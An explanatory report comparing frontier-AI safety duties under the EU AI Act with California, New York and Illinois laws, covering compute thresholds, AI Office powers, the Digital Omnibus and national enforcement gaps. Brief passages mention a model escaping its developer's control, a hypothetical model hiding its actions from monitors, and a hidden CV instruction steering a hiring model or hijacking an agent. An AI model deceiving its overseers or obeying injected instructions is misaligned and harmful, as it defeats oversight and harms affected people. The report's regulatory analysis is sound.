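# How differences between EU member states and between US states affect safety rules for frontier AI

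## Frontier safety duties and the governments that impose them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer for a user, whereas older systems each did one job. The European Union regulates the companies that build frontier models through the AI Act, which covers 27 member states. Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted their own safety laws for these companies since September 2025. The EU and state laws share most of their aims and many of their duties, but they differ in whom they cover, when they apply and who enforces them.

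### Frontier models and the few companies that build them

A model's capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators instead use the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train the model, which engineers call compute. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

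A compute threshold is the number of operations above which a law applies. All three state laws set it at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. The strictest tier of the EU's AI Act, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", starts at a tenth of that, 10^25. The European Commission can also put a model below that threshold in the tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, as set out in the Commission's *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*.

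The state laws also base duties on revenue. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold is a frontier developer and has some light duties, such as reporting incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

The number of models covered is uncertain because the public counts are estimates. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, uses figures from the research group Epoch AI. It counts three models above 10^26 and around fifteen more between the two thresholds as of May 2026. Sexton also relies on Epoch but gives at least 30 models above the EU's line by June 2025. These counts are hard to reconcile, but on either one the EU's line catches several times as many models as the American one. Sexton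 also cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 by 2030, which would make the American line much less selective. By then the revenue test may do more than the compute threshold to limit the heavier duties to a few companies.

Few companies currently develop frontier models. Sexton's list of frontier models in May 2026 has seven entries, one each from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek. CSIS attributes this concentration to the need for computing resources, expertise and the ability to raise money, a combination only a handful of firms have.

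A government's rule on such a model has effects far beyond its own territory. A developer usually trains one model and sells access to it in many countries. If one government's rule leads the developer to run an extra test, or to train the model to refuse questions about nerve agents, users elsewhere usually get that same model. Legislators have also written their laws to apply across borders. The EU's duties bind any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, according to the European Commission's guidance. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state (New York State Senate, 2026). A company with all its offices and chips in Texas can therefore owe duties in both New York and the EU.

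### What a developer has to do

These laws target very large harms. The state statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The EU's concept of systemic risk is wider and includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

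Eight duties recur across the laws, though no single law contains all of them in the same form. A useful hypothetical example is a developer that is large enough for every rule to apply and is about to release a model with unusual skill in biology.

The developer must first write a **safety framework**, a document describing how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The framework might commit the company to hold back any model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen until extra safeguards are in place. The developer chooses these thresholds itself, and the law then requires it to follow them. Under the California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. None of the three state laws sets a level of danger above which a release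 is illegal, so a company may be able to comply by following a weak framework. The California legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but it made the practice compulsory because it found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

**Publication** lets outsiders compare what a developer promised with what it did. The developer puts its framework on its website and, with each new frontier model, a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments. A biologist, for example, could read what the company promised about pathogens and what its tests found. The company may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under the state laws, it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

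**Risk assessment** means finding out what the model can do. For example, the developer might ask people with no laboratory training to plan virus work, some with the model and some with only a search engine, and compare the plans. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. The state laws extend the duty to models that a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the authorities summaries of those assessments every three months unless they arrange another schedule.

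**Mitigation** means acting on what the tests find. The developer could train the biology model to refuse certain requests, or give the full version only to vetted laboratories. Sexton reports that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access in a similar way for computer security in spring 2026, limiting their latest models to selected companies and organizations so that these could patch their software faster.

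The **security of model weights** is a separate problem. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A thief who copies them has the model without the developer's filters and monitoring. One simple precaution is a rule that no employee can export the weights on their own.

**Incident reporting** duties in the state laws cover any critical safety incident, a term the laws define narrowly. Theft of weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count without any injury. If the biology model hid its actions from the company's monitors, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk, the developer would have to report it. The EU's counterpart, a serious incident, also includes violations of fundamental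 rights and serious harm to property or the environment.

**Whistleblower protection** in California and Illinois covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, or use a contract to prevent the disclosure, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law or created a specific and substantial danger. For example, a safety tester with such cause could report that the published summary leaves out a failed test. Employees in other jobs have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

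In an **independent audit**, an outside body checks whether the developer obeys the law and its own framework. For example, the auditor might check the unredacted records of the biology tests to see whether the company ran them before the release, as it had promised. Of the three states, only Illinois requires these audits, starting in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the findings.

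An outside evaluation differs from an audit in that specialists test the model rather than the company's compliance. The EU relies on outside evaluation through its Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories must bring in outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

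Support for the eight duties is uneven. CSIS compared nine texts, including state bills, the EU's code and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four measures in all of them: a framework, its publication, risk assessment and mitigation. It found no clear agreement on outside checks. Legislators added such a requirement to California's bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

### One regulation and three statutes

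The AI Act is an EU regulation, so courts in every member state apply the same rules. It is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States" (last article, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Entry into force and application*). An EU directive would instead set a goal for each national parliament to write into its own statute, often with variations.

Each member state must name national competent authorities, which apply the AI Act on its territory, and set the penalties for some breaches. The main supervisor for frontier models is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, but a provider that reports a serious incident may also have to inform national authorities.

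Each US state can make its own laws within the limits of the Constitution, but federal law can override them, which is called preemption. Congress has passed no statute that imposes general safety duties on frontier developers, so there is little federal law for state laws to conflict with. The federal executive has taken narrower steps. CSIS describes a voluntary scheme, announced in June 2026, that lets companies give the government access to their models before release. In the same month, the government issued an export-control directive that blocked people who are not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

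New York and Illinois have largely copied California's frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom presented that law as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York first passed a different text, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then replaced it with one that follows California's closely, even in the preamble. California's legislature had found that California leads the world in AI innovation and listed better wildfire forecasting among AI's potential benefits. New York's legislature made the same finding about New York and also listed wildfire forecasting. Illinois became the third state to enact such a law in July 2026, using what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's advisory, calls "the same core regulatory template".

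The EU's shared rules are a single text, while the American ones are separate state laws copied from a template, and this difference will matter when someone wants to change them. The Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and the new number applies in all 27 member states. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model every year and recommend updates, but any update the legislature adopts would leave the definitions in New York and Illinois unchanged.

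### Four kinds of divergence

Divergence is a difference between rules that share an aim or a source. There are four kinds, and two laws can diverge in one way but not in another.

Two laws diverge in text when one contains a duty that the other lacks or words differently. Examples are the Illinois audit requirement and the absence of a whistleblower section from New York's amended act.

A rule's scope is the set of models, developers and risks it covers. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls into the EU's strictest tier, but none of the three state laws cover it.

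State laws differ in when their duties begin and how quickly developers must act. California's law has applied since January 2026 and New York's takes effect in January 2027, while Illinois will not require developers to write a framework until 2028. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Enforcement depends on who acts on a breach and what powers they have. California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which is $15 million for a company with a turnover of $500 million. It can also make a provider withdraw a model from the market. The European Commission says it may use these powers where talks with the company are not enough. Enforcement can differ even where the rules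 are identical, because one authority may have staff and money that another lacks. EU member states share the same rules, so the differences among them are mostly of this kind or are delays.

### The question

A layered regime is one in which rules from different governments, or different levels of government, bind the same developer at the same time. Do the differences between the layers strengthen or weaken the safety duties?

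One answer is that layers of regulation add protection. One regulator may catch a failure that another misses, and a state can impose a duty that its neighbors left out, as Illinois did with the audit. Legislatures can also learn from one another's attempts. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy" in this sense, although it hopes their experiments will lead to a federal law.

The opposing view is that, under several layers of regulation, safety staff spend their time fitting the same facts to different forms and deadlines, each authority sees only part of what a company does, and the company can look for the place or level of government that demands least. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, describes the state laws as an "emerging patchwork". Sexton fears that this patchwork could leave some safety risks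 unaddressed, and wants Congress to replace it with a single national standard.

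## How the EU AI Act divides supervision between Brussels and the member states

The AI Act splits supervision between the European Commission in Brussels and authorities in the member states. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), calls this a "hybrid enforcement model". The term fits the Act as a whole but fits the duties on frontier models least well, because the Commission alone supervises those duties, investigates breaches and imposes fines.

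Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce the rules for AI systems. A model is the trained network of weights, and a system is a product that uses a model. If a Danish company uses a general-purpose model trained by Mistral in software that ranks job applicants, the AI Office checks whether Mistral meets the duties for models, and a Danish authority checks whether the software meets the rules for systems. French authorities cannot fine Mistral for breaking the model rules, even though it is a French company.

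### The duties on models

The duties on models come in two tiers. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the lower tier, which covers every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, and show this documentation to the AI Office or a national competent authority on request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough documentation of its capabilities and limits for them to meet their own duties. It needs a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of its training content. A provider that releases its model, including the weights, under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both kinds of documentation, unless the model carries systemic risk.

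Models with systemic risk form the upper tier. Article 51 defines the tier by a model's "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has them, though the provider can dispute this. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the threshold or it learns that the model will, according to an overview of the enforcement rules by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The provider can then argue that its model's particular characteristics keep it from posing systemic risks, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains.

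The Commission can add a model below the compute threshold to the systemic-risk tier, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office. It publishes a list of the models in the tier, and national authorities cannot add or remove models.

Providers in the upper tier have four further duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", so a provider makes one assessment for the whole EU rather than 27 national ones. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

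### One supervisor and one set of fines

Article 88, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" all these duties. The Commission must entrust the work to the AI Office. The practical case for this arrangement is that a frontier model usually reaches all 27 countries at once and few public bodies have staff who can test one. But no national authority can take over if the AI Office misjudges a model or fails to act.

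The Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate its model, order it to reduce a risk, fine it or have the model withdrawn. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request the source code, the weights and every level of access that the provider's own employees have for an evaluation. The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and prepare for them. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach.

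Article 101, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, caps fines at 3% of a provider's turnover, or at €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission has to show that the provider intentionally or negligently breached its duties, gave misleading information, ignored a measure the Commission had ordered or refused access for an evaluation.

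The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines or other measures until 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from providers and held what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their risk assessments. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. AI companies replace their best models quickly, so this last date matters mostly for older models that customers still use.

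### What the member states control

National governments have much more influence over the rules for AI systems. Article 70 of the 2024 text published by the Council of the EU requires each state to name at least two kinds of national competent authority. A notifying authority approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and a market surveillance authority investigates systems already on sale. A state can give both jobs to one agency or divide them among several. The state must provide enough money and expert staff, and report to the Commission every two years on whether these are adequate.

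Article 99 also lets each member state write its own penalty rules, within the upper limits the Act sets for fines. These rules can include warnings and other non-monetary measures, so one state could issue a warning and another a fine for the same breach involving the same recruitment software. This cannot happen with general-purpose AI models, because only the Commission can fine their providers, under Article 101.

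Much of what member states will enforce under the Act also does not yet apply. The strictest rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, and the EU has postponed them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It did so partly because several things the rules depended on were late, including technical standards and the national authorities. The Commission can already enforce the Act's duties on frontier models.

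### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, introduced the postponement and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left Articles 51 to 55, 88 and 101 unchanged. Its main change to the division of powers concerns systems that a company builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The original Article 75 gave the AI Office powers to "monitor and supervise" an AI system if the same provider had developed the system and its underlying model. The amended article makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems and extends this to systems developed by another company in the model developer's corporate group. The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for AI within a very large online platform or search engine, such as a chatbot inside a major social network. These changes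 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

There are exceptions, mostly where a specialized national supervisor already exists. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that national authorities supervise the systems in these exceptions instead. The table shows how supervision is divided.

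| What the provider offers | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A system built on a model from the same company or corporate group | AI Office, with the exceptions below |
| Such a system for critical infrastructure or the courts, or in a regulated product such as a medical device | National authority |
| Certain systems that police, border authorities or financial institutions provide | National authority |
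| A system built on another company's model | National authority, unless it is part of a very large platform or search engine |

Under the change, most of the 27 national supervisors no longer oversee a frontier developer's main consumer products. The change also gives the AI Office stronger powers over those products than over the models inside them. When the Office investigates a system, its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if needed. A national judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary.

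The enforcement powers for models include no such right of entry. The Omnibus lets inspectors' findings be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. This seems to allow evidence from an inspection of a chatbot to be used in a case about the underlying model, although no court has tested this reading.

The Omnibus also changed who learns about incidents. The provider of a high-risk system normally reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the provider now reports to the AI Office, which must pass the relevant information to the authority of the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If such a system injures someone in Spain and its American provider has its legal representative in Ireland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but the new provision does not require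 it to inform the Spanish one.

### How others can bring a case to the AI Office

National authorities, companies and experts can report problems with a model to the AI Office, but none of them can punish the provider.

A national market surveillance authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model where this is "necessary and proportionate" to the authority's own tasks, which mostly concern systems. The Danish authority could make such a request if it needed to know more about Mistral's model to judge the recruitment software. It would have a weaker basis if its only concern was that the model might help someone make a pathogen. Article 88 sets no deadline for a reply. The Omnibus introduced one for systems under the AI Office's control, requiring the Office to tell the national authority within four months whether it will act and to explain a refusal. That deadline applies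 to a request about ChatGPT but not to one about the model behind it.

National authorities can also learn of problems through incident reports, but providers must send them these reports only "as appropriate". Article 55 does not define when a report is appropriate, so a cautious company may report to several national authorities while another reports to none.

Companies that build on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, may notice a fault before a regulator does because they see the model's documentation and use the model every day. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can complain to the Commission about any breach of Articles 53 to 55, in any official EU language. The complaint must give reasons and enough information for the Commission to assess it. The company cannot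 stay anonymous, which could deter a small company that depends on the provider it wants to report. A separate whistleblower tool accepts anonymous reports from people who work with or for a provider.

Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority about a suspected breach of the Act. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this may include breaches by model providers, and that the authority could then refer the complaint to the Commission, but it notes that this reading has not yet been confirmed in practice.

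The scientific panel does not need to receive a complaint before it acts. If a majority of its members agree, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the upper tier. The panel's members may not take instructions from anyone, so a company or government would find it hard to block an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

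These channels give the EU some of the benefit of a layered regime, because a regulator in Copenhagen or a small software company may notice a problem that officials in Brussels overlook. But they do not provide a second enforcer, whereas in the United States, California's attorney general can sue a developer even if New York's decides not to.

### The dispute of 2023

It was initially uncertain whether the AI Act would include central supervision and binding duties for general-purpose models. The Commission's original 2021 proposal dealt mainly with uses of AI and had no separate chapter on these models. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the European Parliament called for binding duties for general-purpose models, then called foundation models, and adopted this as its negotiating position in June 2023.

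In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed such duties in a joint paper. They argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI, not in the technology itself. Under their proposal, which they called "mandatory self-regulation", developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing what their models could do, with no sanctions at first. Industrial policy was part of the background, since France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with much larger American ones.

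Supporters of binding rules replied that some flaws arise in training, and only the model's developer can find and fix them. If the law covered only how models are used, a small company that built a product on the model would be responsible for faults it could not see or fix. This objection is strong for the risks that frontier laws address, because a model that can help design a pathogen has that ability before anyone builds a product on it.

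The negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, which Parliament formally endorsed in March 2024 and the Council in May, according to European Sources Online. Parliament got duties written into the law and backed by fines, while the governments that had resisted got a narrow upper tier and broadly worded duties, with a code of practice to supply the detail. Making the AI Office the central supervisor avoided both 27 national interpretations of those duties and a detailed rulebook that would soon be out of date.

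### The Code of Practice

The resulting Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a further layer between the Act and a company's own safety framework. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the Code adds a list of risks to test for and specifies what a safety framework should contain. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security applies to those with systemic risk. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies, researchers and civil society groups commented on successive versions.

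Providers can choose which chapters to sign. When the Commission published its first list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which matters most for frontier risks. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek was not on the list either. The Commission has since said that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

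The Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign it still has every duty in the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, the company must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission assesses whether those means are adequate. In its guidelines for providers, the Commission suggests that a company could compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

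Signatories of the Code can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow it. The Future of Life Institute points out that this narrows the Commission's monitoring of them, which makes complaints and alerts from others more important. A weakness in the Code could therefore affect the supervision of most frontier developers at once. The member states have some influence through the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which consists of their representatives. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it assesses whether the Code covers the duties in the Act.

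Signing a code of practice does not prove that a company complies with the law. The AI Act gives a legal presumption of conformity only to companies that follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Omnibus confirmed that codes have only "limited legal effect" and removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code is adequate, and providers can rely on a code that it finds adequate. If Meta or another non-signatory disputes what Article 55 requires, the Commission will have to base its case on the Act's broad wording, because it cannot fine a company for breaking a code that the company never signed.

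## How member states differ in applying the Act, and what this changes for frontier models

The member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their national authorities under the AI Act, and at least 21 of the 27 missed the deadline. Some have since done so, but six had not named any authority by June 2026. The delays have little direct effect on frontier models, because the AI Office supervises those models itself. But they can weaken its work indirectly, since it learns of some problems from people and authorities in the member states.

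### How many states have named their authorities

On 17 June 2026, the Future of Life Institute counted nine EU member states that had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Another twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had neither. Germany's law took effect on 29 July, which brings the total to at least ten.

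According to the same tracker, eighteen states still had not finished by June 2026, and the laws of Italy, Slovenia and Finland took effect only after the deadline. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (2025), a study of the states' preparations, found that a week before the deadline most were behind schedule and many had not even made an announcement.

Each member state must tell the Commission which authority is its single point of contact for the public, other member states and EU bodies. The Commission's list had eight contact points in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and three of them (Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain) still needed a final national decision. Denmark and Finland were missing, although both had passed laws naming a contact point, so the list probably lags behind national law.

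The Commission can open an infringement procedure against a late state, which can end with the EU's Court of Justice imposing a fine. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says the Commission "may" open such a procedure and mentions no case. The European Artificial Intelligence Board applies milder pressure. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the states' representatives on the Board compared their experience of market surveillance and prohibited practices on 18 November 2026. That may help officials who already have a mandate, but it does not force a parliament to pass a law.

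### Five states compared

Member states have organized supervision very differently. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, while Ireland divided market surveillance among 15 existing bodies.

| State | Who supervises AI systems | National law |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The network regulator by default, with financial, product and state-level authorities in their own fields | In force since 29 July 2026 |
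| Spain | A new AI agency, with sector authorities | Still a draft in June 2026 |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Statutory instrument of 2025 |
| Italy | The National Cybersecurity Agency | Law 132, in force since 10 October 2025 |
| Denmark | Three authorities, for prohibited practices only | Law 467, in force since 2 August 2025 |

The authorities' powers differ less than their structure, because EU law sets most of those powers. Any market surveillance authority can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, monitor a system remotely, and order corrections. The Act also caps the main fines at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, according to *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Simmons & Simmons.

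**Germany** finished almost a year late, with the most elaborate structure of the five. Its statute, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), has the existing telecoms and energy network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, supervise AI systems that no other authority covers. The financial regulator BaFin covers AI in regulated finance, and existing product authorities cover AI in goods such as machinery. An independent three-member chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur handles sensitive uses such as law enforcement and border control.

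Germany added a fine of up to €50,000 for smaller offences, such as withholding documents from an authority, and exempted public bodies from all fines. Simmons & Simmons doubt that the Act allows this exemption, because under the Act states decide "to what extent" they fine public bodies, which may mean that they cannot rule out fines entirely.

The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Bundestag, 2026), estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur would need 43 posts, about 33 of them for specialist work. It put the yearly cost for all German authorities at €49 million, two thirds of it in the 16 federal states, which supervise their own public bodies' use of AI. The industry association Bitkom warned in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* that the rules for AI used by these bodies could differ within Germany if the federal states do not coordinate.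 The Bundesnetzagentur has a new centre to promote common interpretations, but it cannot impose them on authorities that disagree.

**Spain** created its AI agency in 2023, before the Act was final, but the Future of Life Institute rated the country only partly ready in June 2026 because the law that would name a notifying authority was still a draft.

**Ireland** relied on existing regulators that knew their sectors, so it did not have to build a new agency, but it had 15 bodies to coordinate. The government planned to set up a national AI Office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate them and serve as the single point of contact.

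Italy's Law 132 names a cybersecurity agency as the market surveillance authority and makes it a crime to harm someone by spreading deceptive deepfakes of them without their consent, punishable by one to five years in prison. The deepfake provision is aimed at people who misuse AI, and the law adds no duties for general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. Germany's statute adds none for providers of AI systems either. So neither national legislature has given frontier developers a duty that the common text lacks, whereas Illinois did so with its audit.

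### The gap in Denmark

Denmark legislated early, but only for part of the Act. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, the speech introducing the bill, digitalization minister Olsen (2025) said the bill's purpose was supervision of prohibited AI, such as systems that manipulate people in harmful ways. The resulting Law 467 named the Agency for Digital Government, the Data Protection Authority and the Court Administration as supervisors. It was still in force in July 2026, according to Retsinformation's *Lov om supplerende bestemmelser til forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2025).

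A second bill was to cover the rest. The government asked for comments on it in September 2025 and planned for it to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the response from Danske Regioner (2025), the association of Danish regions. The government introduced the bill in parliament, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026.

This explains a newspaper report that seems to contradict Law 467. *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (B.T., August 2026) reported that Denmark had not yet appointed a national supervisor. The article concerns the transparency rules that began to apply on 2 August, which require chatbots to tell users they are AI and deepfakes to be labelled. The ministry told the newspaper it was still working on the appointments and expected to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse,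 who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

The report shows that the Future of Life Institute uses a lenient standard when it rates nine states as ready, since Denmark is one of them. A state can formally appoint authorities that are able to enforce only a small part of the Act. The report does not cover the duties on frontier models, which no Danish authority would have supervised.

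### Direct effects on frontier duties

A late national law need not weaken the duties on models. France, where Mistral is based, still had only a proposed law on AI supervision in June 2026, but the AI Office can enforce Mistral's duties whether or not France has named a national authority. If national authorities supervised models, France's delay would be one of the most serious gaps in the EU.

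The same is true of OpenAI's models in Greece or Anthropic's in Estonia. National delays mostly affect the products that other companies build on frontier models.

### A hiring tool sold in two states

Suppose the Danish company that uses Mistral's model to rank job applicants sells its software in both Germany and Denmark. The software reads CVs and interviews applicants through a chatbot. The model and the software are the same in both countries, but the authorities that can act on problems with them differ.

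| Problem | Who can act in Germany | Who can act in Denmark |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in Mistral's model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A prohibited feature in the tool | Bundesnetzagentur | The authorities under Law 467 |
| A chatbot that does not disclose that it is AI | Bundesnetzagentur | No authority as of August 2026 |
| A breach of the rules for high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Bundesnetzagentur | No authority until a new law names one |

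A prohibited feature could be one that infers applicants' emotions from video, since the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces. Both countries can enforce that ban, so the difference between them today mostly concerns the chatbot. The rules that would matter most to applicants, such as those on data quality and human oversight, are among the postponed high-risk rules, so not even the Bundesnetzagentur can enforce them before December 2027. If Denmark still has no broader law by then, the gap will grow much wider.

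The German authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, can investigate any tool on sale in Germany, wherever the company is based, because market surveillance depends on where a product is sold. EU data protection law, by contrast, often gives the lead to the regulator where the company has its main establishment. If the company corrects the software for its German customers, it may well ship the same version in Denmark, and Danish applicants would then benefit from German enforcement. But it could also correct only the German version.

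When a German authority finds a breach that extends beyond Germany, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. Under Article 79 of the Act, authorities in those states must then restrict the product too, unless another state or the Commission objects within a set period. This should extend German enforcement to other states such as Denmark, but only if Denmark has an authority to carry out the restriction.

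A fault in the model itself raises a different problem. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a CV that makes the model rank them first. This is a nuisance in a hiring tool, but the same weakness in an AI agent with access to a company's computers could let an attacker take control of the agent, which is much closer to the risks that frontier duties address. The German authority could order the company to protect its hiring tool and ask the Commission to examine the model, whereas no Danish authority would be looking for the fault.

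The AI Office could still learn of the fault, because the Danish company can use the complaints channel for downstream providers and its staff can use the whistleblower tool. If the fault also appears in Germany, one report is enough, because there is only one model to correct. The loss is greatest when a fault appears mainly in a state without an authority. For example, a model's safeguards can be weaker in languages that are rare in its training data, and Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece were among the states that had named no authority by June 2026. Supervisors elsewhere could miss a weakness in Estonian, although an attacker anywhere could use it.

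### Whistleblowers

An employee who reports a frontier developer to the AI Office depends on national law for protection against dismissal. The Office can keep the employee's name confidential, but it cannot reinstate an employee who is dismissed. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and each member state has turned that directive into its own statute, with its own procedures and courts.

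Germany's new statute added breaches of the AI Act to the list of violations that people can report under the protection of its whistleblower law. The addition covers the whole Act, although the rest of the statute concerns only AI systems. A safety tester at a German developer could therefore rely on that protection when reporting a missing risk assessment for a model. In a state that has not updated its list, the same tester might have to argue in court that the directive or some other entry covers the report, and that uncertainty could deter the tester from reporting.

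Differences in national whistleblower law therefore affect frontier developers' duties more directly than differences among market surveillance authorities do. Most frontier developers are American and have most of their safety staff in the United States, where European employment law does not usually protect them. These differences therefore matter mainly for staff at Mistral and in the American companies' European offices.

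### Incident information

The provider of a frontier model must report a serious incident to the AI Office even if a member state has no national authority. But without a national authority, there is no second body to read the report and one fewer possible source of independent evidence.

Where authorities exist, they receive and send information by different routes. In Germany, the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health forwards to Brussels any finding that an unlawful AI system is on sale beyond the country's borders. The Bundesnetzagentur passes on most other reports that the Act requires from German authorities. It also runs a central complaints office, which must forward each complaint to the responsible German authority. The statute does not similarly require the office to forward complaints about models to the AI Office, which is responsible for them. Nothing seems to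 prevent an official from doing so, but the official has to recognize that the complaint concerns the model as well as the product.

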